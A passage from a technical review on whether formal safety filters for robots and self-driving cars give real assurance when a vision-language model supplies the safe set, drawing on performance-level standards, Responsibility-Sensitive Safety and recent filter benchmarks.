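At 12 tasks per hour, a 1% failure rate per task is 0.12 failures per hour, 1,200 times the upper limit for PL a. The required level depends on the possible harm, so preventing a crushed hand requires more protection than preventing a wet laptop. Robots that work beside people commonly need PL d. Supporting PL d by testing alone would take about 36 million failure-free tasks, or almost 1,000 years at 100 tasks a day.

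Instead of running such tests, machine builders calculate the rate from component data, as Ding and colleagues explain. For a switch, these data include how many cycles it lasts and what fraction of its failures are dangerous. Builders also account for duplicate parts, how many faults the system detects by itself, and failures that affect both duplicates at once. No such data exist for a missing rule. A VLM does not wear out like a switch, and if it misreads a scene once, it may misread it every time.

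*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) holds learned vision to a failure rate used for machinery, but for a narrower task. The system uses cameras to predict where a person's joints will be while a robot arm comes to a stop. Conformal prediction, which sets error bounds from held-out data, turns each prediction into a sphere that should contain the joint. The arm moves only if it can stop without touching any sphere.

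The hourly rate of dangerous failures is the number of safety checks per hour, times the probability that some joint lies outside its sphere, times the probability that this leads to contact. The arm makes 900,000 checks an hour, and the upper limit on the probability of a wrong prediction was 1.3%. To estimate how often a wrong prediction would lead to contact, a simulation replayed the failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around the robot. Four of these replays led to contact. The resulting limit was 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour with 99.999% confidence, just inside PL d.

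Consecutive predictions shared 49 of their 50 input poses, so Thumm and colleagues reduced the sample size to account for the correlation. But the test recordings came from one person, and the simulated person was in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes per hour. If the person stayed there for the whole hour and contacts rose in proportion, the rate would be about 26 times as high and would meet only PL a. The researchers call their result "necessary but not sufficient" for PL d because the standard also requires a suitable architecture, fault detection and protection against systematic errors. Their system has a single channel with no backup.

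### Why the controller cannot take over perception's share

Even if the controller is easier to improve than the VLM, improving it cannot make up for a rule the VLM misses. Suppose two kitchens differ only in that one has a wet floor, and the VLM gives the same answer for both. The filter then receives the same safe set and issues the same commands in both, even with a better solver or a steeper α. To be safe in the wet kitchen, it would have to avoid dry floors too. In the 1% budget, a perfect controller would remove only the 0.1% assigned to control.

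A wrong boundary is different if the size of the error has a known limit, because the control side can then absorb it. Suppose the errors in a laptop's position follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 cm. An extra margin of 5.3 cm then keeps the chance of a dangerous error at 0.4%, and 6.2 cm lowers it to 0.1%. As in the correction method of Miao and colleagues, this works only while the error stays within the range the control side allows for.

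### What redundancy buys

Redundancy can reduce perception's share of the risk if the duplicates fail on different occasions. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) run perception, computation and control in parallel on two small computers and present this as a practical path towards PL d. This protects against a broken chip, but if both computers run the same model, a rule that one misses will be missed by the other too.

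Using two different models helps more, but less than multiplying their error rates would suggest. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) compared 17 VLMs from eight model families on questions about images. The correlation between the errors of two models averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. On one benchmark, the 17 models were about as informative as three independent ones. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, depending on the benchmark, the best model was right but the models' weighted vote was wrong.

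For hazards, the filter can enforce every rule that either model reports, without taking a vote. It then misses a danger only if both models miss it. The table shows how often that happens if each model misses 4% of dangers. The 10% common-cause figure is a cautious value that Ding and colleagues take from machinery practice.

| Relationship between the two models' errors | Dangers that both miss |
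|---|---|
| Independent | 0.16% |
| 10% of failures have a common cause | 0.53% |
| Correlation 0.53 (different families) | 2.2% |
| Correlation 0.67 (same family) | 2.7% |
| Identical errors | 4% |

If errors about hazards are as correlated as those Bugaud reports, adding a second model from another family roughly halves the misses. If the errors were independent, it would cut them by a factor of 25. Combining the two models' lists of constraints also keeps the false constraints from both. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) found 11 questions on which independently trained VLMs gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, so agreement between models is weak evidence that a scene is safe.

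A different kind of sensor is more likely to fail on different occasions from the VLM. A simple lidar check can detect a laptop that the VLM has overlooked, but it cannot tell a wet floor from a dry one. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) describes this as a basic limitation of simple monitors, which can detect only some of the main system's errors.

### What lower speed buys

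A slower robot has time for more images before it reaches a hazard. The table gives the chance that CORE's VLM misses a hazard in every image taken over 4 m, with 4.37 seconds per image and a 25% chance of a miss in each. The middle case assumes that the VLM never recognises 3.3% of hazards, the value of γ in CORE's main text, and that its other misses are independent.

| Speed | Complete images | All misses independent | 3.3% of hazards never recognised | Same result in every image |
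|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 m/s | 2 | 6.3% | 8.2% | 25% |
| 0.22 m/s | 4 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 25% |
| 0.11 m/s | 8 | 0.002% | 3.3% | 25% |

If all misses are independent, slowing from 0.35 to 0.22 m/s reduces the risk to 0.4% per hazard. But if there are some hazards the VLM never recognises, the risk cannot fall below the proportion of those hazards, however slowly the robot drives. Lower speed still shortens the braking distance and reduces the force of a collision, but a robot that crosses a wet floor at 0.11 m/s has entered the area the sign was meant to close off.

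## What does Responsibility-Sensitive Safety teach about proofs that assume correct perception?

Car makers faced proofs that depend on perception several years before builders of household robots did. In 2017, Mobileye, a company that makes cameras and driving software for cars, published driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), along with a proof that a car following them does not cause collisions if its information about the road is correct. Mobileye treated perception as a separate problem with its own target error rate. Other researchers have since checked, criticised and extended the rules and their assumptions.

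### Responsibility in place of absolute safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot avoid a collision if its neighbours swerve into it. A car that avoided every such position would have to stay parked. They therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident, though it may still be in one caused by others.

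Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) takes its standard from the duty of care in tort law, which requires reasonable care towards people one might harm. RSS turns this duty into formulas for five rules. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It must take care where it cannot see well, and it must avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

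"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues that test driving alone cannot establish safety. In the United States, human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. Showing that a self-driving car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after every change to the planning software.

### The following distance

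The best-known RSS formula gives the smallest safe gap between a car and the one in front:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B), or zero if this is negative

Here v_r is the rear car's speed and v_f is the front car's speed. The response time ρ is the delay before the rear car brakes, and a is its maximum acceleration during that delay. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, and the front car never brakes harder than B.

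Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.4 m during the response time and reaches 21.5 m/s. It needs another 57.8 m to stop, for a total of 68.2 m. The front car stops in 25 m, so the gap must be at least 43.2 m.

Suppose the front car is moving at 18 m/s, but the perception system reports 20 m/s. The front car would stop in 20.25 m, so the rear car needs a gap of 47.9 m. If the rear car keeps a gap of 43.2 m, it obeys the rule according to its perception data but is about 4.7 m too close. In the worst case, it hits the stationary front car at about 6 m/s.

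The collision happens only if the other worst-case assumptions also come true. If the rear car holds its speed during the response time instead of accelerating, it stops within 60 m and has 63.4 m available. Cautious assumptions about driving can therefore hide a perception error. The table shows the effect of a mistake in each input.

| Wrong input | Assumed value | Real value | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
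| None | – | – | 43.2 m |
| Front car's speed | 20 m/s | 18 m/s | 47.9 m |
| Front car's hardest braking | 8 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 48.2 m |
| Response time | 0.5 s | 0.7 s | 50.8 m |
| Rear car's braking | 4 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 62.4 m |

Sensors on the rear car can measure the speeds and the gap, but not how hard the front car can brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values. If B were infinite, the formula would treat every car ahead as stationary and require 68.2 m, which would prevent normal traffic. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, quotes a response time of 0.3 s and an acceleration of 2 m/s², with the same braking values. These give 34.1 m, so choosing between two reasonable sets of parameters changes the required gap by more than the 2 m/s speed error does.

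### Why the rule prevents collisions

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap falls below d_min, and the rear car must make a proper response. For up to ρ seconds, it may do anything except accelerate faster than a. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe.

The proof is by induction. A collision can only follow a dangerous situation, and every dangerous situation begins when a safe gap becomes too small. From that moment, the proper response either restores a safe gap or brings the rear car to a stop without a collision. When the rear car next starts moving, the gap is safe again, so the same argument covers the next dangerous situation. The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B or rolls backwards.

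RSS also avoids conflicting constraints, which can leave a safety filter without a solution. Each car ahead sets an upper limit on the rear car's acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that adding another sensible-looking rule could create a conflict. For example, a car that also had to speed up when another approached fast from behind might have to accelerate and brake at once. They designed the rules to exclude such contradictions, but a VLM's rules have no such safeguard.

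The RSS rules cover some things the car cannot see. At a junction hidden by a building, the car must assume that another car may be approaching at any reasonable speed. But an object counts as visible under RSS once nothing blocks the line of sight to it, so the rule for hidden objects does not apply if the software overlooks a pedestrian in plain view.

### The error rate that perception must reach

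Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list four kinds of sensing error. The system can miss an object, report one that does not exist, measure a position or speed wrongly, or misread a meaning such as the colour of a traffic light. To judge how errors affect safety, they classify them by their effect on the RSS verdict. In a safety-critical miss, the system takes a dangerous situation for a safe one. In a safety-critical ghost, it takes a safe situation for a dangerous one, and the car may brake hard unnecessarily with another car close behind.

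By this definition, the 2 m/s error is harmless at a gap of 60 m, because the gap is safe at either speed, but at 45 m it is a safety-critical miss. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect a car that drives comfortably to stay far from the limit, so that ordinary measurement errors rarely matter. This expectation about driving habits is plausible, but it is not part of the proof.

A small position error can change whether a car must brake. In one example from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a car drives at 30 m/s towards a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead. A sideways error of 5 m is only about 3% of the distance, but it can determine whether the vehicle appears to be in the car's lane or beside the road. If the vehicle is in the lane and the car has no room to change lanes, the car must start braking at 3 m/s² immediately. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety therefore measures sideways position relative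 to the lane.

The safety target is one safety-critical mistake per billion hours (a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour). Testing this directly would require recording 3.3 million cars for a year. "On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" instead proposes three subsystems that use different technologies and vote on whether a situation is dangerous. The car then makes a safety-critical mistake only if at least two subsystems make the same kind of mistake at once.

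The calculation requires the errors to be nearly independent. For any two subsystems, the probability that both fail may be at most c times the product of their separate failure probabilities, where c is a modest constant. If each subsystem has a probability of at most p of a miss and at most p of a ghost, the vote fails with a probability of at most

6cp²

The factor of six comes from three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of mistake. With c = 1, the target allows p = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, so each subsystem can have one miss and one ghost per 77,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that testing each subsystem separately for about 10⁵ hours is enough.

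However, tests of this length cannot establish c, because a subsystem that just meets the requirement would produce about one miss and one ghost in 10⁵ hours, too few to show whether two subsystems fail together. If 1% of each subsystem's failures also affected another subsystem, c would be about 775, and the bound would be about 775 times the target. Almost all of the saving in test hours therefore depends on assuming that the subsystems fail almost independently.

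The argument for assuming that sensors fail independently is physical. Radar works in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while cameras are affected by weather but not by metal. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it tends to make cameras miss objects and lidar detect objects that aren't there. The argument is reasonable for detecting objects but weaker for interpreting them, because neither radar nor lidar can read the colour of a traffic light and so cannot correct a camera that gets it wrong.

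### What Koopman, Osyk and Weast found

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examined the following-distance rule as part of an outside project to validate RSS. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded the research and employed Weast.

They found that the formula misses some collisions because it compares only the places where the two cars stop, and cars can also collide before then. Suppose both drive at 20 m/s and the rear car has the better brakes, with b = 8 m/s² and B = 4 m/s². With the other values unchanged, the formula gives a negative number, so the required gap is zero. In the worst case, though, the rear car closes in by 0.9 m during the response time and another 1.5 m before the speeds match, so it needs a gap of 2.4 m.

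Koopman and colleagues added a second expression for such cases. The original proof does not cover them because it assumes that b is smaller than B, a condition Hasuo calls crucial. The theorem is still correct, but the proof would not cover software that applied the formula to a car with better brakes than the one in front.

Their broader criticism is that braking varies with tyres, slopes, curves, wet brakes and the exact patch of road under each wheel, so one car may brake on cleared tarmac while the next slides on ice. Hitting a boulder could stop the front car faster than any brakes, and spilled cargo could make the road slippery without warning. One of their examples is a lorry that overturned and covered a highway in slime eels.

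Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires between two cars at 25 m/s, and it ranged from 1.4 m to 727.2 m depending on braking conditions. A car that always kept the largest gap would be useless on a dry road. They reject putting probability distributions into the formula because this would give up much of the benefit of a proof. Choosing "worst" values that hold only most of the time merely hides the uncertainty.

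Their solution divides the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a vehicle is meant to work, into many small domains called micro-ODDs, such as dry flat road or icy hills. Each micro-ODD has strict limits on braking and other values, and engineers can prove safety within it. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has selected a micro-ODD that covers the actual conditions.

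The car can use context to choose a domain. When a ball rolls into the street, a child is more likely to follow, so the car switches to a domain with a very low speed. If nobody has defined a special domain for a situation, the car can drive cautiously, for example below 20 km/h.

This division makes the claim easier to test, because a tester can count how often the car selects the wrong domain, but late updates remain a problem. In a table by Koopman and colleagues, a car that brakes at 0.6 g or better needs a gap of 40.5 m behind one that can brake at up to 1 g, but 338.2 m if ice cuts its braking to between 0.1 g and 0.3 g. They suggest switching domains in advance, for example by slowing down before a bridge in near-freezing weather, but leave the mathematics of these transitions to future work.

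### Proofs that a computer checks

The 2017 proofs were written by hand. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, formalised the longitudinal rules, which cover cars in one lane driving in the same or opposite directions. Using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems with both continuous motion and discrete decisions, they proved that no permitted choice of acceleration leads to a collision. They then derived specific controllers from the general model and translated them into Python in a way that preserves the proof.

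They also generated monitors that test, while the car drives, whether two successive measurements fit the verified model. Such a monitor could detect some perception errors. For example, if the system reports that both cars are moving at 20 m/s but the front car is actually moving at 18 m/s, the measured gap shrinks by 2 m every second. The monitor would flag this if the car measures the gap and the speed separately. If the system always places the front car 5 m too far away, successive measurements are consistent with each other and the monitor doesn't detect the error.

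*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends the proofs to intersections with a formal framework. Like the original RSS work, it focuses on the conditional statement that the proper response is safe if it starts while the RSS condition holds. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains that such statements are feasible to prove because they leave out the inner workings of the car, so a complicated driving system does not make the proof harder.

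RSS can therefore supervise a controller that nobody can verify. An ordinary driving system controls the car while the RSS condition holds, and a simple controller takes over with the proper response when the car is about to violate it. Hasuo notes that engineers must write and prove a rule for each kind of scenario, and that the number of scenarios is huge. Where no rule applies, the unverified system drives without a guarantee. RSS can have missing rules too, but its existing rules stay the same on every journey, and a proved rule remains usable for decades.

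### RSS with uncertain perception

Several researchers have modified RSS to account for measurement errors, including Salay, Czarnecki and others, who proposed PURSS in 2020. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a test based on PURSS that compares the actions RSS allows in the perceived scene with those it allows in a reference scene. An action allowed only in the perceived scene is a potential risk. For example, if the front car is 45 m ahead and its speed is wrongly reported as 20 m/s, RSS lets the rear car accelerate when it should prepare to brake. At 60 m, RSS allows the same actions in both scenes, so the test does not treat the speed error as a risk.

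The review also describes a measure of how much harm an error could cause, the difference between the worst outcomes of the actions chosen in the two scenes. Researchers have applied it to confusion between types of road user, and correctly recognising a pedestrian gives a score of zero.

*Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (2021) starts with a verified controller that assumes perfect information. Its method adds a stated amount of perception error to the model and can also find the largest error the controller tolerates. In one example, a car that stays 60 m behind the car in front can overestimate that car's speed by up to 8.6 m/s and still be safe. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) verifies lane changes to a stopping place. Its case studies leave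 out perception errors, but it suggests allowing for them with the same kind of margin.

Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, replace the fixed bound with a limit on the probability that the true RSS gap is larger than the one the car applies. If errors in the front car's speed are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, a limit of 1% raises the gap in the example from 43.2 m to 48.6 m. A limit of 10⁻⁹ would raise it to about 56 m, but no realistic test set would show whether errors that rare still follow the normal distribution.

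These methods handle uncertainty about the speed or type of a detected object, so another sensor has to catch a missed car. Faults can also make the car stop too often. *The Safety Shell*, a 2023 paper on architectures for automated driving, tested how different designs coped with deliberate faults. The RSS-based design could not keep driving in either of the two tests in which an object stayed in front of the car, and its interventions required braking at 8 m/s². A design with three channels needed such hard braking only in the faster runs of one test.

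### Standards and products in 2025 and 2026

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted RSS to become a common standard with values set by regulators. Its clearest influence has been on IEEE 2846, which Hasuo called the most notable standardisation effort connected with RSS in a 2022 assessment. The standard, published that year, covers the assumptions that safety models make about other road users, such as B in RSS.

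Koopman and colleagues reported in 2019 that Mobileye's test fleet of fully automated cars used RSS. Since then, the company has placed more emphasis on the whole system. Oboril and colleagues, who include Mobileye staff, cite a goal of one collision per million or ten million hours, which is far less strict than the 2017 target of 10⁻⁹ per hour for accidents the car causes. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, November 2024) requires a failure rate no higher than that of human drivers. It also requires the system to eliminate unreasonable risk and the company to disclose which risks it considers unreasonable.

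Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* describes how Mobileye divides the remaining errors. A baby lying on the road, for example, is an unreasonable risk, which the developer must find and remove using the methods of the ISO 21448 standard. Two flat tyres at once count as a reasonable risk. For rare errors that nobody can predict, Mobileye uses an arrangement called Primary-Guardian-Fallback, in which a failure must involve at least two subsystems.

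A production system, the BMW Personal Pilot L3, already uses a similar arrangement. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), it computes separate safety constraints from each sensor channel and switches to a safe fallback path if the car violates two or more of them. According to the same paper, the car-safety standard ISO 26262 lets engineers lower the integrity level of separate channels only if each channel meets the original safety requirement by itself. A radar, for example, would not meet a requirement to stop at red lights because it cannot read them.

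### When the model supplies the rules as well

RSS and a filter with a VLM-built safe set both have proofs that depend on perception, but they ask different things of it.

| | RSS | Filter with a VLM-built safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rules | Engineers, before the car drives | The VLM, for each scene |
| What perception supplies | Gaps, speeds, lanes and types of road user | Positions of objects and the list of dangers |
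| Conflicts between rules | Engineers can exclude them by design | They can appear while the robot works |
| Missing rule | The same gap in every car, open to inspection | May be missing in one image and present in the next |
| Reference for testing perception | The RSS verdict for the true gaps and speeds | People's judgement of what is dangerous |

The last row shows why RSS can define a safety-critical perception error. A tester measures the true gap and speeds, applies the formula, and checks whether the car got the same result. If the VLM classifies moving water over a roll of paper towels as safe, there is no agreed formula for checking that classification.

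Mobileye draws a related distinction on its website between sensing and driving decisions. Fewer sensing mistakes always make a car both safer and better, but a safer driving decision is not always a better one. A car that crept past every parked vehicle in case a child ran out would block traffic, so society has to decide which risks are reasonable. A VLM that writes the rules both interprets the scene and decides which risks are acceptable in a single answer. A better camera or a larger model can reduce its sensing mistakes, but neither determines how much risk the laptop's owner will accept.

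The separation in RSS isn't perfect. Its perception system must also make judgments about meaning, such as whether a light is red, whether a shape is a pedestrian and who has right of way. But the engineers have fixed the possible answers and worked out what the car must do for each, so testers can count the wrong ones.

The micro-ODDs of Koopman and colleagues suggest how a robot could use a VLM in the same way. Engineers could write and check separate rule sets for carrying liquids, carrying sharp objects and working near children, and the VLM would only choose among them. VLM-CASE, the car-following system described earlier, is similar, since its VLM names the road surface and a fixed formula sets the gap. The robot could then select the wrong rule set, or the right one too late, and testers could measure how often each happens. It would still have no rule for a danger that no engineer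 had thought of.

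## Does a formal filter add real assurance once the safe set is learned?

When a vision-language model, rather than engineers, writes the rules, a sceptic can object that the proof only guarantees that the robot obeys rules nobody has checked. A defender can reply that a robot is still safer with an imperfect safe set and a reliable filter than with neither. Several research groups have added barrier filters to learned robot policies, and their results partly support both positions.

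### AEGIS and its "strict" guarantee

Hu and colleagues added AEGIS, their barrier filter for a robot arm's hand, to a vision-language-action model called π0.5. They tested it on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark they built from 16 tabletop tasks, such as moving a bowl from a stove to a plate. They added an obstacle, such as a milk carton or a wine bottle, either close to the target object or in the arm's path. They ran each of the resulting 32 scenes 50 times with slightly different positions, and counted an episode as a collision if the obstacle moved at all.

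Without the filter, π0.5 avoided collisions in 18.69% of episodes and completed the task in 50.88%. With AEGIS, these figures rose to 77.85% and 68.13%. Completion improved partly because a toppled obstacle often falls onto the object the arm has to pick up. The filter added about a third of a millisecond to each control step.

The test was easier than a real kitchen in some ways. The arm kept its hand at a fixed angle, and the VLM received a list of obstacle names to choose from where possible. The VLM also named exactly one obstacle per scene, so a second obstacle would have had no constraint.

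Hu and colleagues claim "mathematically proven strict safety guarantees", but their theorem assumes that the fitted ellipsoid encloses the whole obstacle. Their software may violate this assumption because, to remove noise, it discards the fifth of the measured points farthest from the centre before fitting the ellipsoid, and some of those points may belong to the obstacle.

In sample episodes from all four parts of the benchmark, h never fell below zero, which Hu and colleagues take as confirmation that the filter works. But the arm disturbed the obstacle in about 350 of the 1,600 episodes. They attribute these collisions to misidentified obstacles, inaccurate locations, ellipsoids that were too small, and parts of the arm behind the hand.

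### Does the proof cover only the part that rarely fails?

In the CORE trials, enforcement never failed. A sceptic can conclude that the proof certifies a component that was already reliable, while perception causes the accidents. Ravichandran and colleagues found that the same barrier controller prevented most unsafe tasks when a VLM supplied the rules and none when it used geometry alone.

One reply is that the filter itself rarely causes enforcement to fail. The unfiltered π0.5 disturbed the obstacle in four out of five episodes. Another is that enforcement is less reliable on robot arms than on CORE's slow ground robots. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extended AEGIS from the hand to the wrist and forearm, using five ellipsoids. With stationary obstacles, guarding the extra links reduced collisions from 31.31% to 25.19% of episodes.

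Agarwal then gave the filter the obstacle's exact shape and motion from the simulator. In a test where the obstacle moved 30 cm during the episode, the robot still collided in 18.43% of episodes, compared with 22.44% when the filter relied on cameras. Better perception could therefore have removed only about a fifth of the collisions.

The paper describes several gaps between the theorem and the running system. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoids. The filter predicts how the wrist and forearm will move, but the arm's own controller may move them differently. Each command stays constant for 50 milliseconds while the obstacle keeps moving. If the quadratic program has no solution, the software executes the policy's original command and logs the event. Agarwal does not report how many collisions each gap caused. The benchmark also counts a collision when the obstacle shifts by a millimetre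 without the arm touching it.

The sceptic's point therefore holds for CORE but not for these arms, where much of the remaining risk lies in the feasibility and model assumptions. The proof did not prevent those collisions either, but it did identify conditions for an engineer to check, such as the missing ellipsoids on the forearm. Fixing that omission had a measurable effect.

### Words that invite false confidence

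The terms "provable", "strict" and "zero violations" can mislead an owner even when each is technically correct. Brunke and colleagues' 0.00% violation rate, for example, counted violations of constraints that their own system had generated. An owner who takes these terms at face value may leave a laptop within the robot's reach or let the robot work faster.

A defender can answer that this is a problem of wording and that recent authors have been more careful. Agarwal lists the theorem's assumptions, explains which ones the real system breaks, and treats the reduction in collisions as an empirical result. Park and colleagues describe their barrier as a practical margin, not a formal certificate, but they do so in an appendix, which an owner is unlikely to read. None of these studies measured how much users trust a robot after hearing that it has a proof, so the size of this effect is unknown.

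### Unfamiliar scenes

A deeper objection concerns places that nobody can describe in advance. A perception system can estimate its error rate in scenes that resemble its training data, but in other scenes it first has to detect that the scene is unfamiliar. That detection depends on the numbers into which the network compresses each image. If the network compresses a new hazard and a familiar harmless object into nearly the same numbers, no later software can tell them apart. Nobody can prove that this never happens, so on this view nobody can prove safety in an open world, and a conditional proof only assumes the part that nobody can prove.

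The reply is to accept the impossibility and claim only that the robot is safe if a stated list of assumptions holds. Engineers can then measure progress by how far they shorten the list or make its items easier to satisfy. They can also restrict where the robot operates, for example to one known kitchen, but the safety claim then doesn't cover other homes.

The objection also applies to a policy trained to behave safely without a filter, because that policy has to recognise new hazards too. It limits what anyone can claim about the filter but is not a reason to remove it. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026), a position paper, uses the same weaknesses to argue for separate safety layers, pointing out that vision-language models (VLMs) hallucinate, locate objects poorly and misjudge their own uncertainty. It adds that serious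 physical failures are rare worst cases, whereas training mostly improves average behaviour. This argument is persuasive for a safety layer with its own source of information, but a layer that gets its safe set from a VLM has those weaknesses too.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* reports tests of eleven VLMs on 500 images of a robot arm, half of which showed a violation of a stated rule, such as a disturbed object. The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of the violations, and five of the others detected less than 10%. Newer models may do better, but a filter that misses almost half of the violations would provide weak assurance.

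### What the filter makes unnecessary to trust

The invariance theorem holds for any proposed command, so the safety claim doesn't depend on any assumption about the policy, which may have billions of parameters that nobody can interpret. With a filter, most of the safety evidence should carry over when the policy is retrained, whereas without one an engineer would have to repeat the safety tests each time.

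Agarwal's results partly support this. Shortening the policy's computation changed its commands, but the filtered collision rate rose only slightly in the test with the moving obstacle, from 22.44% to 22.92%. With stationary obstacles, it rose by 1.75 percentage points. The evidence from the original policy carried over approximately, so a new policy still needs some retesting.

With the filter, safety also depends on a premise that an engineer can measure, rather than on a general hope that the policy is careful. Agarwal deliberately moved the ellipsoid away from the obstacle and measured how much of the filter's reduction in collisions, compared with no filter, remained. A 25 mm displacement left 92.0% of the reduction, and a 50 mm displacement left 72.6%. The real perception system's median error was 20.8 mm. When the obstacle itself moved 50 mm while the estimate stayed frozen, only 27.6%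 of the reduction remained. An engineer can turn these numbers into requirements for accuracy and update speed.

Failures also become easier to trace. Agarwal found that in six of 624 episodes, the VLM gave one obstacle a plausible but wrong name, so the filter guarded a different object. The overall collision rate was 22.44% with both the VLM's names and corrected ones, so the error would not have shown up in that rate alone. A policy that goes directly from images to movements has no intermediate obstacle name to check.

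The policy still matters, however. In Park and colleagues' system, the filter does not change the command that opens and closes the gripper. If the policy opens the gripper above a laptop while holding a cup, it violates no constraint. The theorem covers only the hand's motion, so releasing objects safely depends on the policy.

A filter can also push the arm into positions missing from the policy's training data. Hu and colleagues saw the arm avoid an obstacle and then fail to complete the task for this reason. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) tries to reduce the problem by training on more varied demonstrations. In Agarwal's tests with still obstacles, the share of episodes in which the arm avoided the obstacle but did not finish the task rose from 1.50% to 21.94%. An unfinished task is often harmless, but a robot stuck holding a hot pan is a new hazard.

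The filter also intervenes often, correcting about a quarter of all control steps in Agarwal's tests. When a policy needs this much correction, any gap in the safe set is likely to matter soon.

### Filters for the whole arm and for spoken rules

Wilkinson and colleagues use a filter that covers the whole arm and the object it holds, without having to name hazards. Their software combines lidar and camera data into a map of occupied space and treats everything occupied as forbidden. It then solves Poisson's equation over the free space to get a smooth function h that is zero on every surface and positive between them.

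On SafeLIBERO, the full-body filter raised collision avoidance from 23.1% to 91.2%, or to 76.7% without the constraints on the held object. AEGIS reached 73.0%, although Wilkinson and colleagues gave it the correct name of each obstacle. The full-body filter completed fewer tasks than AEGIS (55.5% compared with 68.1%), and the two completed about the same number without a collision. In one group of tasks, the policy kept reaching for objects that the filter would not let it touch.

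Wilkinson and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the map is conservative. An obstacle that no sensor has seen, or a held object that slips in the gripper, can still cause a collision. Because the robot has to touch something to do its job, the software on the real arm erases the target and its destination from the map, using boxes drawn by a learned detector. A misplaced box would open a gap in the safe set. The method still depends less on learned recognition than one that needs a complete list of hazards.

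*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* instead learns the filter itself. A user states a rule such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". A neural network called a critic estimates how close the robot will come to breaking the rule if it takes the proposed action and then behaves as safely as it can. If the critic estimates that the robot would come too close, the software tries other actions and takes the acceptable one closest to the proposal.

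One network can thus handle many rules without retraining. In a grabbing task, the robot hit the object named in the sentence in 26% of episodes when steered towards it, and touched an unnamed object in 74% when steered towards that one, so the filter responded to the sentence. With objects missing from its training, it hit the named one in 52%. The paper states that the filter does not guarantee obedience. Collisions are also harder to trace to a cause, because learned software both interprets the rule and enforces it.

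The table compares each filter with the same robot unfiltered. It can't be used to rank the methods because the tasks and definitions of a collision differ between rows.

| Filter | What counts as an obstacle | Episodes with a collision, without → with filter | Tasks completed, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | One object that a VLM names | 81.3% → 22.2% | 50.9% → 68.1% |
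| Wilkinson and colleagues | Everything on the map except the target | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
| Agarwal, mostly moving obstacles | One object that a VLM names, tracked by camera | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles | Every object except the one the policy attends to | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% |
| *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, grabbing task | Objects that the user names | 76% → 46% | 100% → 40% |

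All five filters reduced collisions, but the lowest rate was still almost nine times the earlier budget of 1% per task. The researchers designed these scenes to provoke collisions, so rates in an ordinary kitchen would probably be lower.

### When the policy and the filter make the same mistake

With a filter in place, harm occurs only when the policy proposes a dangerous movement and the filter lets it through. If D is the share of episodes with a dangerous proposal and m is the share of those that the filter fails to stop, the rate of harm is D × m. For AEGIS, D is about 81% and m is about 27%, which gives the 22% in the table.

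The important quantity is m in the episodes where the policy goes wrong, which may differ from the filter's average error rate. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models a self-driving car whose policy fails on one hazard in 100,000 or one in a million if perception detects the hazard, and on one in 1,000 if perception misses it. If perception misses one hazard in 1,000, both fail on the same hazard once per million hazards. If every miss made the policy fail, this would happen once per thousand.

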